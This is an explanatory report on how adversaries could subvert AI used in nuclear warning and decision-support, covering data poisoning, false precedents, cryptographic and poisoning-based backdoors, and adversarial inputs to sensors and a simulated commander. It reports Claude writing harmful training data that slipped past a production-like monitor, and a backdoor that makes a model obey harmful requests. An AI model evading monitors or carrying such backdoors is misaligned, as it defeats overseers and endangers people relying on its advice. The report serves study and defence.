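# Subverting AI in nuclear decision-making, and designing it to stay secure if its algorithm is stolen

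## What would an AI do in nuclear decision-making, and why would an adversary want to subvert it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders to its forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the American one is among the best documented. By some estimates, the American version includes more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of them Cold War equipment that the Pentagon is now replacing. The replacement programme has forced a decision about how much of the work to give to artificial intelligence (AI).

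Most proposals for AI in nuclear decision-making concern decision-support systems, which give people assessments or options but do not make the decision. Hardly anyone proposes that software should launch missiles. An adversary who could make a decision-support system give a wrong answer at a chosen moment could influence a nuclear decision without access to a weapon. The adversary might corrupt the data the system learns from, manipulate what its sensors pick up, tamper with the computers around it, or steal it and study it at leisure. Theft raises the old question from military cryptography of whether a system can stay secure once the enemy knows how it works.

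### How a model learns and runs

Older warning software follows rules that engineers wrote, such as raising an alert when a heat reading passes a certain level. In machine learning, engineers write a formula with adjustable numbers and use a computer to find the numbers from examples. The numbers are called weights, the search for them is called training, and the resulting program is called a model.

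A toy model for telling rockets from fires receives two readings from a heat source, its brightness and its rate of climb, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The model computes s = brightness + 3 × climb − 5 and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A rocket with brightness 2 and climb 2 gives s = 3 and a score of 0.95. A large forest fire with brightness 3 and climb 0 gives s = −2 and a score of 0.12. A training program found the 3 and the −5, which are called weights. It started from arbitrary numbers, ran the formula on past rockets and fires, measured how far the scores were from the right answers, shifted each number slightly in the direction that shrank the error, and repeated this thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model simply applies the same arithmetic to new readings. Real models take in images, radar tracks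 or text and can have billions of weights, so engineers usually cannot tell from the weights why an input got its score.

How well such a system works depends on the examples it learns from. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, note that no nuclear exchange has ever taken place, so developers must rely on simulations, wargames and exercises. They add that human officers learn from the same limited record. The lack of real cases also makes a model's scores harder to trust. A score of 0.95 means a 95 per cent chance of a missile only if someone has compared the model's scores with a large number of real outcomes, which is impossible for large nuclear attacks.

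### From sensor to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review gives NC3: detection, warning and attack characterisation; adaptive nuclear planning; conferences in which the President decides; receipt and execution of the President's orders; and management of the forces. In a crisis, roughly speaking, information goes from the sensors to the President, and orders then go from the President to the forces.

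Infrared satellites are likely to detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket engine, and ground radars track the missile in flight. When the readings pass preset thresholds, software classifies the event and raises an alert. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that American practice requires at least two independent kinds of sensor to agree, a rule known as dual phenomenology. The rule leaves some room for judgement. Hays thinks that indications from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President.

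An obvious use of machine learning here is to reduce false alarms, a long-standing problem. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes today's American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what the machines detect. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument.

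The next stage is fusion, which merges satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and other intelligence into a single picture. AI is in strong demand here because the data arrive faster than analysts can read them. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked industry for software it calls the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software is to combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports and produce "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". It must do so within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts may go to an analyst who takes part in each step, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows. The request covers missile and space threats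 in general, not nuclear use specifically, but most NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and a decision about nuclear retaliation would start from the same kind of alert.

In the next stage, assessment, software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and analysts compare the tracks with other intelligence to judge whether the alarm is genuine. Saltini and colleagues report interest in AI that can tell warheads from decoys and detect changes in an adversary's behaviour. Agahi doubts that machines are as well suited to the second kind of task as to the first, because whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

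Then the President confers with military and civilian advisers and chooses among strike options. Many are prepared in advance, and planners at US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, can tailor others to the crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, compare and re-rank these options as new intelligence comes in. If the President decides to strike, he or she confirms his or her identity with a set of codes, and software composes an authenticated message. The message goes out by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which submarines can receive underwater. AI might also be used at this stage to find a path for messages through a damaged or jammed network.

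A good deal of this is informed guesswork, because much of NC3 is secret. Saltini and colleagues say they have "connected the dots" from public documents. In one case, they expect AI in a naval data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI.

### Finding the other side's missiles

AI has a different role in targeting. Russia and China put many of their long-range missiles on trucks that move around, because an enemy cannot easily destroy a launcher without knowing where it is. Together with submarines, these launchers form a second-strike force, meaning weapons that the owner expects to survive an attack and be able to use in retaliation. To threaten the launchers, an attacker has to find them in satellite and radar images, tell them apart from decoys and ordinary trucks, and track them until a weapon arrives.

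In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the software of the time was not good enough. Image recognition has improved enormously since then. Better AI shortens the search and improves tracking, but a launcher can still drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn report from RAND's modelling that, even with good tracking, an attacker using a submarine missile ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by would be enough.

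Conventional forces already use such tools. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes a Pentagon intelligence and targeting platform whose models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can then compare the weapons available for a strike. The explainer adds that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

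### How far nuclear use has gone

Informed people disagree about how much AI has entered NC3 itself. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that integration was very probably under way. Two months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with what General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025. He said his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the architecture of nuclear systems.

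The most recent expert judgement is less enthusiastic than Cotton's. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for instance on AI that helps protect NC3 against cyber attack. CBS News also reported in March 2026 that an internal Pentagon memo pointed to the use of Anthropic's models in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. But "nuclear weapons" covers everything from warhead research to launch orders, so the memo is weak evidence that AI is being used in NC3.

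Less is public about other countries. Perimetr is a Soviet-era system for delegating launch authority to field commanders if the leadership stops communicating. Russian media accounts, which Geist and Lohn cite with some reserve, say that it still exists and uses some form of AI. China's NC3 is simpler and newer than that of the United States or Russia, and Saltini and colleagues think this lets China adopt modern technology faster. Public evidence shows AI supporting nuclear decisions through intelligence, missile tracking and conventional targeting, but there is much less evidence that it is used in the decision itself.

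### Why human control of launch does not protect the advice

Governments have mostly responded by promising that humans will make the decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, though Shanahan points out that it is not binding. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. General Cotton went further and promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* such decisions as well as executing them.

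Even with the human in the loop that Cotton promises, that human relies on what the software shows. If a model has labelled a missile as debris, or rated an exercise as preparation for war, the officer, the adviser and the President may all use their own judgement but base it on false information, in some scenarios with only minutes to decide. Shanahan stresses automation bias, the tendency of people to over-trust machines, which he expects to be worst under the time pressure and stress of a crisis. Geist and Lohn expect that once an AI plays parts of military wargames at a superhuman level, commanders will probably treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers, whether or not that skill carries over to a real nuclear crisis.

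Leaders may not know that a model contributed to the advice they receive. Shanahan worries most about systems next to NC3, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the language models that analysts use to draft assessments. A conclusion from one of these can pass through several reports and reach a nuclear planner with no record of where it came from. He therefore wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

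The two-sensor rule also gives less protection if one model reads and merges both feeds. The rule guards against a faulty satellite or radar because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. But an error in the model can affect both feeds, so they no longer provide independent checks. Human operators who can still look at each raw feed separately would restore some of that independence, if they have time.

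### The RAND workshops

The RAND study by Geist and Lohn is the clearest early treatment of subversion. It drew on three workshops where nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers considered the period up to 2040. At the first, in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017, 16 participants worked through imagined futures such as a Russian lead in strategic weapons and a Pakistani nuclear strike that turns back an Indian invasion. The second, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants, including well-known AI researchers. At the third, in Arlington on 9 June, 15 participants considered the problems from the first two. They included officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

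The sharpest disagreement, in San Francisco, was over whether AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent specialist in models that learn to produce convincing fakes, replied that most machine-learning techniques are inherently open to manipulation, which the enemy could exploit to keep its launchers hidden.

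Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps:

- Complacents think that the hard problems, such as seeing through decoys or judging an opponent's moves in an escalating crisis, will defeat even advanced AI for lack of data, so little will change.
- Alarmists would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. They add that a tracking system can do harm merely because a rival believes it works.
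- Subversionists start from the fact that an adversary can trick the AI. They do not agree on whether that is good or bad news, since the same weakness could protect a hidden missile force or blind a warning system.

The camps are a way of grouping arguments from invited experts, not survey results. Geist and Lohn suspect that the AI experts who took part cared more about safety than is typical in the field, which would make the Complacents look rarer than they were. The Complacents believed the work was too complex for AI, but by 2026 the Pentagon was using AI for some of it, fielding software that turns intelligence into options for commanders in seconds. The software's adoption doesn't establish that those options are good.

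The study names three ways an adversary could subvert such a system. In the toy model above, hacking would mean breaking into the computers to change the brightness reading on its way in, the weights, or the score on its way to the display. A training-data attack, or data poisoning, happens earlier. If enough of the past rockets in the training set are labeled "fire", training will produce weights that score rockets low, even though the computers work as designed. Geist and Lohn say an adversary could do this through an insider, a break-in, or false samples in openly available data, or by behaving for years in a way that sets a misleading precedent. Input manipulation works on the finished model, without changing the computers or the training. The attacker gives the model an adversarial input, which is crafted to get the wrong score, such as a rocket that somehow reads as slow to climb.

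An attacker can manipulate an AI's inputs without access to the trained model, so guarding the computers does not fully prevent this kind of attack. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that it may be harder in nuclear matters than in the image-recognition experiments that made it famous. The attacker in those experiments could alter any pixel at will, while an attacker trying to fool a nuclear system might have to move troops in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order, without knowing exactly what data the system takes in. In a passing remark about sharing such a system with rivals, they also say its designers should assume the enemy will get the algorithm.

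### What an attacker might want

An attacker could want the system to miss a real attack, an error called a false negative. Geist and Lohn imagine an adversary who believes it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will judge safe even though missiles are on their way. The adversary would only need to fool the other side briefly, since a delay of a few minutes could use up most of the victim's time to respond before the warheads land.

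The opposite aim is to cause a false alarm. Soviet warning systems produced one without any sabotage in 1983, when a malfunction showed an American strike that did not exist. A state that fakes its own attack invites real retaliation, so doing this deliberately makes more sense for a third party that wants two rivals to fight, or for a state that wants to watch how its opponent's forces react and thinks it can end the deception before they retaliate.

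An adversary can also steer the system's advice, which is subtler and doesn't depend on a real or fake missile launch. To do this, it distorts the system's estimate of what an opponent intends or will tolerate. The other side may then back down because the attacker seems readier to escalate than it is, or fail to prepare because the attacker seems harmless. Shanahan expects adversaries to try fabricated audio or video of leaders and tailored disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staffs watch. The fictional crisis that Hays uses to illustrate NC3 at work begins with months of cyber operations, including attempts to poison AI training data.

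Hiding forces from targeting is the most defensive of the aims and very likely the most common. A state that relies on mobile launchers has good reason to learn how to fool the models that look for them, even in peacetime and with no plan for war. But the same skills can serve the less defensive aims, because a team that knows how to make a launcher look like a lorry has learned something about how the other side's recognition software fails.

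Finally, the attacker may only want the victim to stop trusting the system. This is far easier than the other aims. A deception meant to hide a missile attack has to work at one particular moment, against several kinds of sensor, without being rehearsed on the real system. But a few unexplained errors may be enough to undermine trust, or a credible leak that somebody has tampered with the training data. Officers would then have to choose, possibly during a crisis, between ignoring a tool that still works and relying on one that may not.

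## How could an adversary corrupt what the system learns?

Data poisoning, or tampering with the examples a model learns from, puts errors into the model's weights before the system enters service. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts this with propaganda, which affects only people who read or watch it. An officer who relies on a poisoned model may never see the false data behind its advice.

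In mathematical terms, poisoning is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The inner problem belongs to the developer, who has a set of examples D and looks for the weights with the smallest error on them. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who can add or change a limited number of examples, P:

- Developer: find w(P), the weights that give the smallest error on D and P together.
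- Attacker: choose P so that a model with weights w(P) errs on the inputs the attacker cares about and does well on everything else.

Attackers want the model to do well on everything else because it would otherwise fail its acceptance tests. They can rarely solve the outer problem exactly, because they would have to repeat the training for every P they consider and they usually do not know D. But it is often enough to practise on a stand-in model with similar data, or to pick a P that seems likely to work. Geist and Lohn noted in 2018 that antivirus researchers were leading much of the work on such attacks, since theirs is one of the few other fields where somebody is trying to make the software fail.

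### Where the data come from, and who can reach them

There has been no nuclear exchange to learn from, so a model has to learn from simulated attacks, exercises, test flights, space launches and the peacetime movements of the other side's forces. If an engineer changes the assumption about how quickly warheads slow down in the atmosphere, every simulated attack changes too, and there is no data from a real attack to expose the mistake.

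On the other hand, these data are much harder to reach than text on the public web. A warning model would learn mostly from a state's own satellites, radars and classified simulations, and nobody can edit a classified radar archive the way they can edit Wikipedia. Real missile flights are also rare enough for specialists to examine each one by hand. Geist and Lohn expect any AI in the nuclear enterprise to be carefully protected, but also to be a high-value target.

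This protection helps much more against some of the four listed routes for tampering with training data than against others. An insider can get past most of it, because someone who labels radar tracks or maintains a simulator already has permission to change the data and knows which files colleagues rarely check. An outside hacker has to break in first and swap the data without leaving any sign of the change. Developers can make this harder by storing a digital fingerprint of each file and checking it before training, but a matching fingerprint only proves that the file has not changed since somebody approved it.

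An adversary can plant false samples in open sources without breaking into anything. Those samples are unlikely to reach a model trained on classified radar tracks, but they are much more likely to reach the general-purpose language models that analysts may use to summarise reports, because developers train those models on enormous amounts of public text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public data set typical of those used to train language models. Hershkovitz describes a Russian-linked operation, the Pravda Network, that has put manipulated content into open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia, from which developers may later collect it. Hershkovitz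 also worries that analysts consult the same sources, in which case an analyst who checks the model's answer could find the same false claim and take it as confirmation.

The remaining route is to set a false precedent, which gets around the protection. The rival behaves misleadingly where the other side's sensors can see it, and the sensors add that behavior to the archive.

### How a false precedent works

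Suppose a warning system counts how many mobile missile launchers leave a rival's bases each week. It raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of past weeks. The standard deviation measures how far the weekly counts typically lie from their mean. If the mean is 10 launchers and the standard deviation is 2, the alarm sounds when the count exceeds 10 + 3 × 2 = 16.

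The rival now sends out more launchers in half of the weeks, averaging 15 with the same standard deviation of 2. Once the record contains equal numbers of quiet and busy weeks, its mean is 12.5. Its spread also grows, because the averages for quiet and busy weeks each lie 2.5 from the overall mean. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes 2² + 2.5² = 10.25, so the standard deviation is about 3.2. The alarm now sounds at 12.5 + 3 × 3.2, or about 22. A dispersal of 20 launchers, which would easily have set off the old alarm, no longer triggers it.

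The rival can get the same result with less effort. If a fraction p of the weeks are busy, the alarm sounds at

10 + 5p + 3√(4 + 25p(1 − p)).

This reaches 20 when p is about 0.24, so one busy week in four is enough to hide a dispersal of 20. The calculation is a small case of the two-level problem. Here the developer's part is a fixed formula, and the rival looks for the behaviour that takes the least effort to push the answer past 20.

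Careful data handling does not help much here, because the launchers really did leave their bases and the satellites counted them correctly. An analyst might notice that there are now two kinds of week and give the busy ones their own alarm level, but that level would be 15 + 3 × 2 = 21, which is too high to catch a dispersal of 20. Keeping the old level of 16 would catch it but cause many false alarms. If the counts follow a bell curve, about three busy weeks in ten would go over 16, and after a year the officers on duty would probably have stopped taking the alarm seriously.

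The scheme has drawbacks for the rival. Moving launchers uses fuel, wears out vehicles and crews, and gives the other side's trackers practice. Other signs may also reveal real preparations, such as unusual radio traffic or leaders moving to shelters, and faking all of them every month would take far more resources.

Armies used this method long before machine learning. During 1973 Egypt repeatedly called up reservists and massed troops near the Suez Canal, then sent them home. Israel responded to one of these scares in the spring with a costly partial mobilisation, and no attack came. When Egyptian troops massed again at the start of October, supposedly for an autumn exercise, Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The exercises were only one cause of the surprise. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put much of the blame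 on intelligence officers' fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. Still, the case shows that human judgement does not reliably protect against a false precedent. A model that updates itself from recent data would make the same mistake without anyone having to be persuaded.

### Backdoors

A false precedent makes a system less sensitive all the time, so a long run of missed events might reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and the model works normally until then.

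Suppose the toy model that tells rockets from fires has a third reading, flicker, which is 1 if the heat source pulses in a certain odd pattern and 0 otherwise. The attacker slips flickering rockets labelled "fire" into the training data. Training then gives flicker a large negative weight, say −8. An ordinary rocket with brightness 2 and climb 2 still has s = 3 and a score of 0.95, but the same rocket with the flicker has s = −5 and a score of 0.01. Real rockets do not flicker like this, so the model does as well as before on every accuracy test that uses real rockets. Anyone who looked at the toy model's weights would notice the −8, but in a model with billions of weights the backdoor can be spread over many of them.

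A backdoor appeals to an attacker planning ahead mainly because it can stay inactive until it is needed. In what Hershkovitz calls dormant poisoning, an adversary prepares the effect in peacetime and triggers it in a crisis, and in the meantime the defender cannot be sure whether the model is clean.

The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the model at the right moment. That is fairly easy if the model reads text, since the trigger can be an odd phrase in a document that the system is likely to collect. If the model analyses data from a warning satellite, the attacker would have to make a missile's exhaust pulse in the right pattern, and the pattern would have to survive the atmosphere, the sensor's noise and any processing before the model. A backdoor is therefore more plausible in a language model that summarises intelligence than in a model that classifies launches.

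### How many poisoned examples are enough

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that larger training sets did not protect models against the backdoors they tested. Researchers had usually expressed the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were fairly safe because even 0.1 per cent of their training text is an enormous amount to forge.

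The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

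The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken, and the rise at the end of training was over 200. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, less than a thousandth of the share of Dolma that an attacker could supposedly reach through Wikipedia.

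The pattern also held for other backdoors. In a smaller experiment, the team continued training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The team also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

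This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a language model from simple backdoors, at least up to 13 billion weights. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, and the pattern may not hold for them. Souly and colleagues also note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that developers use to make a model safe, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model underrate one country's readiness for war, in fluent and plausible prose, might need many more examples.

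The figure of 250 is even less useful for judging attacks on closed military data. On the public web, 250 documents are impossible to notice among billions. But if an attacker managed to add 250 forgeries to a classified archive of 2,000 real missile tracks, they would make up a ninth of the total, and the specialists who examine each track would probably ask where they came from. A large set of simulated tracks would hide forgeries better, and an insider with access to the simulator could produce as many as the attack required.

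### Why checking the data may not find the poison

Testing each batch of data separately before adding it to the rest may miss poisoned data. A defence ministry that buys labelled images from a contractor, for example, could train a small trial model on them and look for strange behaviour. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which poisoned data that did almost nothing alone created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

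The simplest of these experiments used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the bottom right corner and labelled them all as 7. They trained the network on these together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 that had no patch there. When they then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the network read at most 0.3 per cent as 7, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure for patched images from 9.8 to 6.2 per cent, so the amount of data alone can't explain the rise.

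In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so from these images alone the model could learn to associate either one with the label 7. The clean images show the same digits without the patch and with different labels, so the model learns to associate the patch with the label 7.

In a stranger version, the researchers told one copy of a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

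Clarke and colleagues offer a simple formula for how much of the hidden trait comes through:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. These constants were chosen to illustrate the shape of the effect, so the match between 0.76 and the measured 72 per cent is little evidence for the formula. The formula does explain why clean data must be of the same kind as the poison to raise L. In the German experiment, adding general instructions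 instead of clean lists had no such effect.

These results come from small models and poison that the researchers made themselves. Clarke and colleagues did not test larger models with full fine-tuning, or the first stage of training. But the conditions for the effect are fairly common in military data. A curated archive typically contains many similar examples from several suppliers, and even one supplier's file format could serve as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks before combining data from different sources, but have not tested whether this works. For now, a clean result on one batch is weak evidence that a model trained on all the batches is safe.

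Another precaution is to have software screen the training data and reject anything suspicious. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this at Anthropic by asking Claude, the company's own model, to write training data that would give a small research model harmful tendencies while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when it had the monitor to practise against and enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since an outsider would not normally have the monitor and Anthropic also relies on other defences. This method would not work on an archive of radar tracks, where fiction would be conspicuous. It is more of a concern for language models that summarise intelligence, because their training data include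 a lot of fiction.

### When the attacker trains the model

A contractor who trains the whole model has much more power than an attacker who controls only some of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The paper proves that a dishonest company can deliver a model that passes every test the bank can run, and then sell customers a slight change to their application that guarantees approval. A government that buys a warning model from a contractor is in a similar position.

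Their more general construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which lets anybody check them. The dishonest trainer builds the checking procedure into the model, which then treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. If an input does contain one, the checking procedure changes the answer. Someone without the secret key could test the model for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor, and even seeing the attacker use it would not help them produce another such input.

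The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The proof also covers only efficient tests, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking procedure from anyone with the model's weights, so an inspector might recognise it.

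They also have a construction that even that inspector cannot detect. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training leaves alone. The dishonest trainer uses the correct program and data but hides a secret pattern in the random numbers, which lets the trainer flip the model's answer by adding the key to an input. An inspector who has all the weights and training data still cannot tell these numbers from untampered ones without solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base future codes on them. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

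Neither result means that every military model could contain a backdoor that no test will find. The version that resists inspection of the weights exists for simple networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether something similar would survive when all the weights are repeatedly adjusted, as they are in most modern networks. A signature also has to reach the model intact, which is easy in a digital loan application and very difficult in the glow of a rocket engine seen from orbit. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, could make the signature less fragile, but how much they would help with a real sensor is unknown. A buyer can also limit the trainer's power by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed steps, although producing such a proof takes much more computing than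 the training itself.

An attacker who can only poison the data cannot get this protection from cryptography, at least in the most common kind of attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover backdoors that enter the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger too. If the trigger is so well hidden that no efficient procedure could learn it, the model will not learn it from the poisoned examples either, so there is no backdoor.

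Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the trigger was a cryptographic problem believed to be unlearnable.

The difficulty for nuclear systems is getting labelled examples. Kaneko's defender has inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that do not, and knows which are which. Companies can collect such examples by attacking their own models or by studying past incidents. The owner of a nuclear warning system would probably have none, because a competent attacker would keep the trigger hidden until the one time they needed it.

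## How could an adversary deceive the system's sensors and image recognition?

An adversary who cannot poison the training data can still try to fool the trained model with an adversarial input. To make one, the adversary looks for the small change to an input that most increases the model's error. In an image, the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model detects missile launchers in satellite images. For each image, it receives 1,000 features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe different parts of the image. It multiplies each feature by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the model reports a launcher. For one image of a launcher, the total is 0.8 above the threshold.

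The attacker lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but 1,000 of them lower it by 1.0. That is more than the margin of 0.8, so the model no longer detects a launcher, even though no single feature has changed enough to stand out.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each feature moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000). A model can therefore pass many tests on noisy images and still be fooled by someone who knows which way to move each feature.

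The attack also depends on having many features to change. The toy model that distinguishes rockets from fires has only two, brightness and climb, with weights of 1 and 3. To reduce a rocket's s from 3 to 0, where the score is 0.5, the attacker would have to lower both readings by 0.75, a quarter of their scale. In an image with millions of pixels, much smaller changes to each pixel can add up to the same effect.

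Modern networks do more than add up weighted features, but for small changes to the input they behave roughly as if they did. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast the model's error grows as each part of the input increases. Training uses a gradient too, but it adjusts the weights to reduce the error, while the attacker adjusts the input to increase it. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

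x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x).

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and ε is the most that any single number in the input may change. The sign is +1 or −1, depending on which direction increases the model's error. An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the exact gradient, but one without them can create the altered input using a similar model, and it may also fool the target.

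### A simulated commander

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) used this method against a program that commands troops. The team, from Purdue University and the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with a version of the strategy game StarCraft II that the Army had adapted to look like ground combat. The program had to attack across a dry riverbed in one scenario and defend Fort Irwin in California in the other. It had learned by trial and error, gaining 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and losing 10 for each of its own units destroyed. At every step it received a map of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 numbers about the units. The researchers altered both the map and the list before they reached the program.

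In most cases, the program's median score fell steeply even when ε was 0.05. At 0.1, which the researchers considered the best compromise between damage and secrecy, the program sent troops to parts of the map where there was no enemy. Some units moved back and forth on the spot. The aircraft, which were critical to winning the riverbed battle, finished with about 2 per cent of their health. At Fort Irwin, the program retreated from the advancing enemy instead of pursuing it. Changes to the map caused most of the drop in performance, as the linear example would suggest, since the map has 65,536 pixels and the list only 287 numbers.

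The attack was unreliable when the changes were small, and one version of the program, which played worse than the others even when it wasn't attacked, was barely affected by larger changes. A strong version also resisted the attack when the researchers stopped its training early. Both versions gave nearly the same orders whatever small changes the researchers made to the input, which protects against deception but is undesirable in a commander.

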